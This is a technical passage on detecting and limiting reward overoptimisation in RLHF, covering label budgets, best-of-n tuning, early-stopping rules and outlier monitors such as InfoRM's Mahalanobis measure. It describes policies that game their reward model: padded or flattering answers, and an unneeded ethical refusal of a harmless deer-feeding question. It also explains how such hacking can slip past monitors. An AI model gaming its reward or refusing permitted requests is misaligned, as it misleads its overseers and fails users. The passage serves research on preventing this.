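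Two of their precautions are useful to anyone labelling checkpoints over several weeks. Most batches included comparisons between the starting policy's summaries and human-written ones. A change in the annotators' standards would have shifted the win rate in these comparisons, but it stayed roughly constant. They also fitted a model that predicted the winner from which policies wrote the two summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Setting the lengths equal in this model reduced the trained policies' win rates by about five percentage points. If responses keep getting longer during optimisation, this correction can change which checkpoint appears best.

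### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose annotators compare responses from two checkpoints to the same prompts, and the better checkpoint wins a share 0.5 + δ of the time. To detect this with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, a team needs about

n = 1.96 / δ²

comparisons. That is roughly 200 for a 60% win rate, 780 for 55% and 4,900 for 52%. Testing every neighbouring pair among 20 checkpoints at 780 comparisons each would take almost 15,000 labels.

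Comparing two checkpoints directly takes fewer labels than comparing each with the reference policy and subtracting the win rates. To detect a five-point difference, the second method needs about 1,560 comparisons per checkpoint, which is four times as many in total as the direct method.

Even 780 comparisons give only a coarse picture. In the running best-of-n example, gold reward follows d − 0.2d² and peaks at 6.25 nats. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 at each checkpoint, and annotators always pick the better response, a 55% win rate corresponds to a difference of 0.18 standard deviations. A checkpoint is that much worse than the peak only if it is below 2.4 nats or above 11.9 nats.

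Annotators in the training data of Stiennon and colleagues also disagreed with the researchers about 27% of the time. If those labels are wrong, a true win rate of 55% would be measured as 52.3%, and detecting it would take about 3,700 comparisons. A majority vote of three annotators raised agreement from 72% to 77%, but it needs three labels per comparison. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to 1/(2a − 1)², where a is the agreement rate, so majority voting would need about twice as many labels overall. It is better to collect single labels on more comparisons.

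Choosing the better of two checkpoints takes far fewer labels than proving that it is better. If the team keeps whichever checkpoint wins more comparisons, 160 comparisons give a 90% chance of choosing correctly when the labels favour the better checkpoint 55% of the time on average. Mistakes become common only when the checkpoints are almost equally good, in which case choosing the wrong one does little harm.

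### One labelled pool for every n

With best-of-n, the team does not need new labels for each n, because increasing n only shifts weight towards the responses that the reward model ranks highest. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, use this fact in a method called HedgeTune. As before, Q(u) is the average gold reward at position u in the proxy's ranking. Differentiating the gold reward of best-of-n with respect to n shows that the best n satisfies

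∫ Q(u) · (1 + n log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for low positions and positive for high ones, so a small increase in n moves weight from low positions to high ones. At the best n, this no longer helps because the responses losing weight are as good on average as those gaining it. For example, suppose that Q(u) = u for all but the top 1% of responses, which are worthless. The best n is then between 9 and 10, and these two values give the same gold reward. The budget is about 1.4 nats.

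HedgeTune starts with proxy and gold scores for a sample of responses. It replaces each proxy score with its rank, estimates the integral from the sample, and searches for the n at which the integral crosses zero. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which chooses among n responses at random but favours those with higher proxy scores. In that case, the team fixes n and tunes how strongly the choice favours higher scores.

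The search is easy if gold reward has only one turning point as the setting increases, but best-of-n can produce more than one. Suppose gold reward is 1 for positions from 0.5 to 0.7 and from 0.98 to 0.99, and zero elsewhere. The gold reward of best-of-n then rises to 0.26 at n = 2, falls to 0.11 at n = 11, and climbs back to 0.25 at n = 69. This is a counterexample to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that there is only one turning point for any bounded gold reward, provided that increasing the setting steadily shifts probability towards higher-ranked responses, as it does in best-of-n. Their proof applies a theorem about a fixed function to one that changes with n. The gold reward of best-of-n does have at most one peak if Q rises and then falls no more than once, which a team can check roughly on its labelled sample.

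The method needs gold scores for a one-time calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge, or from a stronger reward model that costs too much to run every time. In their more realistic experiments, they used a gold model to label between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons and trained 44-million-parameter proxies on these labels, with 25% label noise in some runs. Each proxy then chose among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where gold reward rose and then fell, they could find the best n, and tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak without the later decline. Where the proxy always conflicted with the gold reward, the reference policy was the best choice.

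These experiments don't show how few labels are enough, because the gold model scored all of the roughly 10 million responses. The effective sample size of a random set of human labels would also shrink quickly as n grows. At n = 100, it is only about 20 for 1,000 labelled responses.

A team can avoid much of this problem by choosing which responses to label, since proxy scores require no annotators. It can rank responses by proxy score, divide the ranking into bands, and label some responses from each. The best-of-n winner falls between quantiles a and b of the ranking with probability bⁿ − aⁿ, so the team can use these probabilities to weight the bands' averages for any n. The table gives an invented example in which annotators compare each response with a random one from the reference policy.

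| Position in proxy ranking | Win rate | Weight at n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.9 | 47% | 90% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 80% | 9% | 56% | 37% | 0% |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 85% | 0.9% | 9% | 54% | 37% |
| 0.999 to 1 | 40% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| Estimated win rate of best-of-n | | 50% | 69% | 79% | 57% |

The estimated peak is near n = 50, or 2.9 nats. With 200 comparisons per band, or 800 in total, the standard error is two to three percentage points for every n in the table. However, the team has to generate thousands of responses per prompt to fill the top band. The calculation also treats quality as constant within each band, so narrower bands help where quality starts to fall.

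### Searching between checkpoints

For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, the team has to label responses sampled from the checkpoints, because responses sampled from the reference policy are of little use once the KL divergence from it exceeds a few nats. If gold reward has a single peak across the checkpoints, the team can skip most of them.

The team starts by comparing two checkpoints inside the range. If the later one loses, the peak must come before it, so the team discards that checkpoint and everything after it. If the later one wins, the team discards the earlier checkpoint and everything before it. It then compares the winner with a new checkpoint and repeats. With well-chosen spacing, six comparisons can find the best of 33 checkpoints, whereas comparing every neighbouring pair takes 32. At 160 labels per comparison, that is 960 labels instead of 5,120.

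A wrong verdict can discard the part of the range that contains the peak, and later labels won't bring it back. On a smooth curve this usually does little harm, because two nearly tied checkpoints are either both close to the peak or on opposite sides of it, in which case the search keeps the peak whichever one wins. Real runs are less smooth. In the story-writing experiments, for example, ratings jumped suddenly. More labels at one checkpoint cannot remove such jumps if they are real changes in the policy, so the team should pool responses from several neighbouring checkpoints.

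Fitting a curve needs even fewer labelled checkpoints, provided they lie on both sides of the peak. In the running example, suppose the team compares the checkpoints at 2.25 and 12.25 nats with the reference policy, using 400 comparisons for each, then fits d(α − βd). Under the same assumptions about quality and annotators as before, the peak estimate has a one-standard-error range of 5.4 to 7.1 nats. Stopping at either end of that range would lose about 0.5% of the best gain.

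If the team labels checkpoints at 1 and 4 nats instead, both before the peak, the range widens to 2.7 to 11.3 nats, and stopping at either end loses 12%. The team should therefore train past the suspected peak and save the checkpoints, even though it expects to discard the later ones. Label noise at the rate above would roughly double the standard errors. The estimate also depends on the formula, so labelling a third checkpoint is a useful check.

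### Settings tuned on other tasks

Labels from one kind of task may give the wrong setting for another. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, studied this with simulated robots. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions, a second simulator predicted and scored the outcome of each, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers added three kinds of error to the scoring simulator: random noise in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and one that responded too strongly.

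They then replaced best-of-n with soft best-of-n and tried several values of β, which here sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. For each error, the table gives the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule, at the β they highlight.

| Error in the scoring simulator | β | Best-of-75 | Soft best-of-75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy object positions | 2 | 44.5% | 45.8% |
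| Arm responds too strongly | 8 | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 16 | 48.7% | 53.0% |

No single β was best on both task completion and safety for every type of error. The evidence that the best value varies is modest, because each figure comes from 600 episodes and the difference between two figures has a standard error of nearly three points.

They also tried to calibrate the scoring rule by adjusting the relative weight of safety and task progress using true scores from a few tasks. On one group of tasks with the over-responsive arm, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. But across all 57 held-out cases the rate rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with the under-responsive arm the calibrated weights made both completion and safety worse. A language model's reward model may likewise fail differently on coding questions and on requests for advice. The calibration labels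 should therefore cover the full range of prompts, and the team should check the chosen budget separately on each major type.

Khattar and colleagues also found that the safe completion rate may have more than one peak as N increases. On one group of obstacle-avoidance tasks, it fell from 34% at N = 30 to 14% at N = 50, then partly recovered at N = 75. With 50 episodes per point, the recovery could be due to chance, but an interval search that assumes one peak could not establish whether it was.

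### Stopping after repeated declines

Where a task has an automatic test, a team can measure quality during training without paying annotators. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for companies that run many customers' training jobs on shared computers. The rule stops a job after two consecutive falls in its evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. Its precision, the share of stopped jobs that were overoptimising, was 98.3%, and its false-alarm rate was 1.5%. Stopping every RLHF job at a fixed fraction of its planned length had a precision of 57.1% and a false-alarm rate of 64.5%.

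All of these jobs were simulated with artificial training curves. The researchers built 60% of the RLHF jobs to peak between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then decline, and the rest to keep improving, apart from noise. A rule for spotting declines should do well on such data, so the result is weak evidence of how often the rule would be right in real training.

The false-alarm rates are also easy to misread. The fixed-fraction rule stops every RLHF job, so its false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF jobs must be 100%. The published rate of 64.5% is consistent with a count that also includes healthy jobs of other types, which the rule never stops. If EvalStop's published 1.5% was counted the same way, it would be about 2.3% of healthy RLHF jobs.

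In the simulation, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with less than 1% when evaluating after every 30%. Requiring one decline before stopping a job stopped many more jobs, while requiring four stopped almost none.

Two consecutive declines in human-labelled quality are weak evidence that quality is really falling. If quality has levelled off and ten successive measurements differ only by independent noise, there is a 77% chance of seeing two falls in a row at least once. Stopping on a plateau does little harm, but the same noise can also lead the team to stop a run that is still improving slowly. Before acting on two falls, the team should directly compare the latest checkpoint with the best earlier one, using fresh prompts.

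### When optimisation also misleads the evaluator

Fresh labels remove the reward model's own errors from the measurement, but not the errors it learned from people. In the running example, if annotators share a quarter of the reward model's error, their preferences peak at 12.25 nats instead of 6.25, and collecting more labels only estimates this wrong peak more precisely.

People can approve of responses that experts would reject. Stiennon and colleagues designed their labelling process after earlier work produced summaries that annotators rated highly but researchers considered fairly poor. Those annotators had preferred summaries that copied text from the source. For the new project, the researchers trained annotators, gave them regular feedback, and asked them to write down what a summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. Writing this down first exposed ambiguities that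 annotators might have missed after reading the post.

On summaries from the starting policy, these annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On harder comparisons, where both summaries came from the same optimised policy, the researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so more time and discussion can remove much of the disagreement, but not the mistakes that everyone makes.

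Optimisation can make such mistakes more common by favouring wrong answers that look right. Suppose annotators approve every correct answer. At an early checkpoint, 60% of answers are correct and annotators also approve 30% of the wrong ones, so they approve 72% of answers overall. At a later checkpoint, only 55% are correct, but annotators approve 45% of the wrong ones, so overall approval rises to about 75% even though accuracy has fallen.

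A team can include some questions whose answers it knows but the annotators don't, and track how often the annotators approve wrong answers at each checkpoint. If approval of wrong answers rises, the team should treat the point where human preference peaks as an upper limit on the optimisation budget. It could also give annotators more time, reference material or help from experts.

Model judges have the same weakness. The robot experiments show that searching harder can find more of an automatic evaluator's errors. When the noisy simulator selected only among actions it predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on that simulator's predictions could have removed them. Training optimises less directly against a judge it doesn't use, but it can still exploit any errors the judge shares with the reward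 model.

A small number of human labels can correct a judge's win rate. The judge compares many responses at a checkpoint, people label a random subset of those comparisons, and the team adjusts the judge's overall win rate by the difference between the judge's and the people's win rates on that subset. If the judge agrees with people 80% of the time and its errors are balanced, this requires about a third fewer human labels than using human labels alone. The team has to measure the difference again at each checkpoint because the judge's bias may grow as the policy changes. The corrected win rate is still an estimate of what the annotators prefer, including their mistakes.

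### Retraining the reward model on the new labels

The team can also use new labels to train a better reward model, which may allow more optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues did this as they went along, adding roughly 17,600 comparisons for their final reward model. In about 8,300 of these, both summaries came from the same optimised policy, at either 9.4 or 19.0 nats. Such comparisons cover the region where the old reward model had the least data.

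The formula of Gao and colleagues for repeated rounds, which assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up, implies that dividing a total distance d between k rounds increases the final gold reward by

βd log k

New rounds help by limiting the damage that β measures, because each round stops before its reward model becomes too inaccurate. They don't change any shortfall that α captures, such as the effect of random noise in the proxy.

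With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.79. Covering the same total distance in two rounds would raise the gain by 1.24, or 69%.

The experiments of Wolf and colleagues tested repeated rounds in a different form. In each of four rounds, they collected simulated preferences on 1,000 prompts using responses from the latest policy, then trained a new reward model and optimised again. Beyond about 200 nats, the first round's gold reward fell below zero, while the later rounds' stayed positive. (These were small policies with 410 million parameters and a very weak KL penalty, so the distances are not a guide for other runs.)

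The way each round used earlier results made a large difference. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one when the models were small, but with larger models it was almost as good as training on all the comparisons.

Restarting each round from the original reference policy gave the best results. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to the assumption that distances add up, did much worse. Policies that had overoptimised were hard to recover, and in the third and fourth rounds their average gold reward never rose above zero. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters helped, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

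This is an imperfect test of βd log k, because each round ran for 6,000 steps and could go well past its peak, whereas the formula describes several shorter rounds. It still shows that stopping too late in one round can spoil the next if training continues from the same policy. Restarting from the reference policy avoids that, but the formula then no longer applies because distance does not accumulate across rounds. Any benefit has to come from the better reward model, which will probably peak at a different KL from the old one, so the team needs to keep some of its labelling budget for checkpoints of the new run.

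## Warning signs in the policy's own outputs

Fresh labels take time to collect, so a team also needs a signal it can compute at every checkpoint. A program can test whether the policy's responses still resemble the text the reward model was trained on. If extremal Goodhart effects cause the fall in gold reward, the responses should resemble that text less as quality drops. Disagreement within an ensemble is one signal of unfamiliar text, but it requires several reward models. Other monitors need only one reward model, or none, and no labels during the run. They detect unusual responses, which are not necessarily worse.

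### An outlier test inside the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, propose a reward model called InfoRM that makes such a test possible. InfoRM compresses each prompt and response into a list of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network turns the list into a score. During training each number is random, with a mean m and a standard deviation s that the model computes from the text. Training minimises

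prediction loss + β · KL(distribution of the numbers, standard normal)

This KL divergence is measured on the reward model's internal numbers and is separate from the policy's KL budget. Each number adds ½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²) nats to it. A number with m = 0 and s = 1 for every text adds 0 nats, but it also carries no information about the text. Raising m to 2 for some text, with s still 1, adds 2 nats. At β = 0.1 that adds 0.2 to the loss, so the total loss falls only if the preference-prediction loss drops by more than 0.2. This penalty, called an information bottleneck, pushes the reward model to drop features of the text that don't help predict which response people prefer.

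Before optimising the policy, the team runs reference-policy responses through InfoRM and computes the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their number lists. For a new response with list z, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

which measures distance relative to the ordinary variation in each direction. Suppose there are only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response that is 2 above the mean on the first number has D² = 4. One that is 1 above the mean on the second has D² = 25, because reference responses hardly vary in that direction.

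If the reference lists follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are numbers in each list. The p-value of a response is the probability that a reference response would lie at least as far out. With two numbers, it is exp(−D²/2), or 0.14 and 0.000004 in the example. Miao and colleagues count a response as an outlier if its p-value is below a cut-off such as 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses that are outliers. With a cut-off of 0.01, it should be about 1% for the reference policy.

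That 1% holds only if the team has enough reference responses to estimate Σ, which has 8,256 distinct entries for 128 numbers. The table shows how many new responses from the unchanged reference policy the test would flag if the distribution were perfectly normal.

| Reference responses used to estimate μ and Σ | New reference responses flagged |
|---|---|
| 500 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1.4% |

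With 500 reference responses, MOP would exceed one half before training had changed the policy. Miao and colleagues also discard reference responses that lie far from the rest, to bring the remainder closer to a normal distribution, and apply a mapping that makes outliers easier to distinguish. Either step could change the false-alarm rate. A team should therefore measure MOP on reference responses that it did not use to estimate μ and Σ, and use the result as its baseline.

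Using many numbers also makes it harder to detect a change that affects only one of them. If a policy's responses shift by three standard deviations on a single number, the test flags about 55% of the responses when it uses two numbers but only 4% when it uses 128.

### Evidence from four models

Miao and colleagues tested InfoRM with Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, all open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained reward models on Anthropic's published comparisons, optimised policies with PPO, and sampled responses to prompts from fifteen datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as hacked if it was very repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed from the question. In one example, a user asked how to set out food for wild deer. The policy trained against a standard reward model refused on ethical grounds, then repeatedly told the user to seek help and support.

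On all four models and fifteen datasets, hacked responses lay far from the reference responses, while the policies' other responses stayed close. The researchers tracked MOP during training on three datasets for every model, and on all fifteen only for Llama 2. Under a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In the later stages of those runs, GPT-4 also preferred the policy's responses less often.

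This evidence is impressively broad, but GPT-4 was checking for gross faults that an ordinary policy rarely commits, so responses with those faults were unsurprisingly outliers. A fluent answer with a subtle factual error would have met none of the three criteria. The evidence is also mainly plots of the two groups of responses, which do not show how many hacked responses the test misses or how many good ones it flags.

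The pattern did not hold for standard reward models, whose internal representations contained many outliers that were not hacked. A team with an ordinary reward model would have to train a second one, an InfoRM, and run it alongside the first, though it could use the same comparisons and would need no new labels.

In the early-stopping experiment, the researchers trained a Llama 2 policy against a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On two sets of general-assistant prompts, with GPT-4 again as the judge, the stopped policy had a substantially higher win rate than the policy from the full run, and it also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. The researchers' account of the experiment includes no stopping threshold, so another team cannot copy the rule. They compared the stopped policy only with finished runs, not with the best checkpoint, so the stopping regret is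 unknown.

The KL-penalised policy was also a weak baseline on Anthropic's helpfulness prompts. In the main experiments, InfoRM's policy beat it in 64% of comparisons on those prompts, but beat the policy with no penalty in 59%. On the harmlessness prompts, the penalty reduced InfoRM's wins from 64% to 35%. The same coefficient apparently made the policy worse on helpfulness and better on harmlessness, which suggests that the two kinds of prompt needed different KL budgets. Beating the penalised policy on helpfulness prompts is therefore little evidence that MOP stops training at a better point than a well-chosen KL budget would.

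### When the distance becomes a penalty

Miao and colleagues also subtract γ times the Mahalanobis distance from the reward during training, so that the policy avoids outliers. With GPT-4 as the judge, adding this penalty to InfoRM clearly improved the Llama 2 policy on harmlessness prompts (39% wins, 16% losses, the rest ties) but barely improved it on helpfulness prompts (28% wins, 24% losses). The Mahalanobis penalty also beat a KL penalty, by 57% to 13% on helpfulness and 30% to 24% on harmlessness. A likely reason is that a policy can change its wording a great deal, and so increase its KL divergence, without moving far in InfoRM's representation.

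MOP stayed low in these runs, which the researchers count as further confirmation that the penalty works. This is weak evidence, because the penalty acts directly on the distance that MOP measures. The same problem arises with ensembles when disagreement is part of the reward. The researchers also used MOP to choose β and γ. They chose 0.1 for both, the smallest value they tried at which MOP did not rise late in training. A team that tunes its settings this way needs a different check for the final run.

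### Unusual responses that are better, and bad ones that are ordinary

Optimisation is supposed to change what the policy writes. If the reference policy almost never asks what a vague request means, and annotators like it when a model asks, a policy that learns to ask will produce many outliers as it improves.

InfoRM's own score can cause the same false alarm. If the score is a linear function of the internal numbers, a response that scores k standard deviations above the reference average has a Mahalanobis distance of at least k. With two internal numbers, every response that scores more than about 3.03 standard deviations above the average is an outlier, however good it is. The good responses in the experiments mostly stayed near the reference responses, so these false alarms were apparently not common there. But many of the good responses that Miao and colleagues print are fuller versions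 of the reference policy's answers, and a policy that learns a new skill might produce responses that look quite different.

The opposite error is more dangerous because the monitor gives no warning. Suppose that 20% of the reference policy's responses flatter the user, and optimisation raises this to 80%. The policy has moved by only 0.83 nats, and none of the flattering responses is an outlier, since the reference policy often produced them too. Proxy B in the earlier example with five outputs caused harm in the same way. Best-of-n only chose a common output more often, so no outlier test would have detected the problem.

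A policy that loses its variety can escape detection too. At one checkpoint in Raychev and colleagues' runs, nearly all of the policy's stories began with the same line, but each story might still look normal by itself. If a policy gave the same typical response to every prompt, MOP would fall to zero. Comparing the mean and covariance of the policy's responses with μ and Σ would reveal this, and would also be more sensitive to small shifts. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations in one number leaves MOP close to 1%, but it moves the average of 1,000 responses by more than nine standard errors. However, the comparison is just as sensitive to improvements, so it detects change earlier without giving better evidence of harm.

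### Distance from the reward model's training data

The reward model's accuracy depends on whether a response resembles its training comparisons, but the outlier test measures distance from the reference policy's responses. Miao and colleagues justify this by assuming that the comparisons consist of responses from the reference policy. In their experiments, however, the comparisons came from Anthropic, while the reference policies were open models fine-tuned on a separate collection of chatbot conversations. A response can therefore be typical of the reference policy but unlike the reward model's training data. A team can guard against this by computing a second μ and Σ from the responses in the comparisons.

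*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* proposes BSPO, which estimates how likely each next token is in the reward model's training data. During reinforcement learning, BSPO lowers the estimated value of tokens that the data do not support and leaves the others unchanged, which steers the policy back towards familiar text. The paper proves that the supported part of the policy keeps improving until it reaches the best policy within the supported region. This improvement is in proxy reward, so the policy can still exploit any error the reward model makes on familiar text.

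Checking that each token has a non-negligible probability is a weak test of a whole response. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 10% given the tokens before it, the response has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. Repetitive text could also pass, because a language model tends to assign a high probability to another copy of a sentence that has already appeared several times.

The policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of a language model passes to the next, are another possible source of warning. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that two responses had more similar hidden states in the deeper layers if both were preferred or both rejected. Responses with more similar hidden states also tended to have closer rewards. Their method feeds the policy's last-layer hidden states into the reward model's scoring layer and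 updates that part of the reward model after each policy update. It raised win rates on a chatbot benchmark by 5.2% to 8.0% over the same reinforcement learning algorithm without it.

Those results concern better training, and using hidden states as a warning sign takes a further step. Hidden states change whenever the policy's parameters change, even if the text stays the same, so distances between checkpoints are hard to interpret. Running every checkpoint's responses through the frozen reference policy would keep the measurement fixed. The updates also use no new labels. They treat the reward model's highest-scoring response in each group as the better one and its lowest-scoring response as the worse one, so if padded answers already score highest, the update reinforces that mistake.

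### Length, repetition and other counts

Simple counts would have revealed several of the failures described earlier, including the spread of lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments and the loss of readable answers in Sahoo and Shenk's run. Miao and colleagues found that responses grew much longer under a standard reward model than under InfoRM. A team can track all of these with almost no effort, along with refusals, phrases repeated within a response, and openings that recur across responses.

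Average length alone is an ambiguous warning sign, because people often prefer more detail. It is more useful to track the share of responses longer than, say, 99% of those in the reward model's training comparisons. Those comparisons contain almost no evidence about whether more text is better beyond that length. The team should also count responses that reach the token limit, since a cap on length can make the average level off while the problem continues.

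Each count detects only a fault that somebody thought of in advance, and adding more counts produces more false alarms. If 20 independent counts each give a false alarm at 1% of checkpoints, 18% of checkpoints will have at least one false alarm. A count is still easier to act on than MOP, because a person can read the flagged responses and decide within minutes whether they are bad.

### Setting the alarm

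The cut-off for p-values determines only how often the test flags an ordinary reference response. The team must also decide how high to let MOP rise before stopping training. If the baseline is 1% and the team tests 1,000 responses per checkpoint, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points, so a reading of 2% is unlikely to be due to chance. Such a reading shows that the policy has changed, but training may still be improving it.

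In this invented example, the right threshold depends on how much the non-outlier responses improve. Gold reward is measured relative to the reference policy's average, and every outlier is a hacked response with a reward of −1. At one checkpoint, 1% of responses are outliers and the rest average 0.50, so the overall average is 0.485. By the next checkpoint, the other responses have improved, but there are also more outliers. The table shows the MOP above which the overall average has fallen.

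| Average of the other responses at the next checkpoint | MOP above which gold reward has fallen |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | 1.7% |
| 0.55 | 4.2% |
| 0.60 | 7.2% |

The threshold depends on how fast the other responses are improving and how bad the outliers are. MOP measures neither, so the team would have to take the threshold from a rehearsal, as with λ in an ensemble's stopping curve.

A team could instead wait for a sudden jump, such as a change in MOP ten times as large as the average change so far. The team then doesn't have to choose a fixed level of MOP, but the rule depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. The rule never triggers if MOP climbs by one percentage point at every checkpoint.

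An alarm also cannot show when average quality peaks. It goes off only once the policy is producing a number of outliers, so if those responses are bad, the damage has already begun. Average quality may still be rising then because gains in the other responses outweigh the damage, or it may have been falling for some time because of faults that do not show up as outliers.

The team also can't convert MOP into a KL budget. Raising MOP from 1% to 50% takes at least 1.6 nats, and making every response an outlier takes at least 4.6 nats, but a policy at 50 nats could still have a MOP of 1%. The team should therefore save every checkpoint and log its KL. If an alarm goes off, the team can pause training and have annotators compare the current checkpoint with several earlier ones. Even if no alarm goes off, the team should stop at the KL budget it set by other means.
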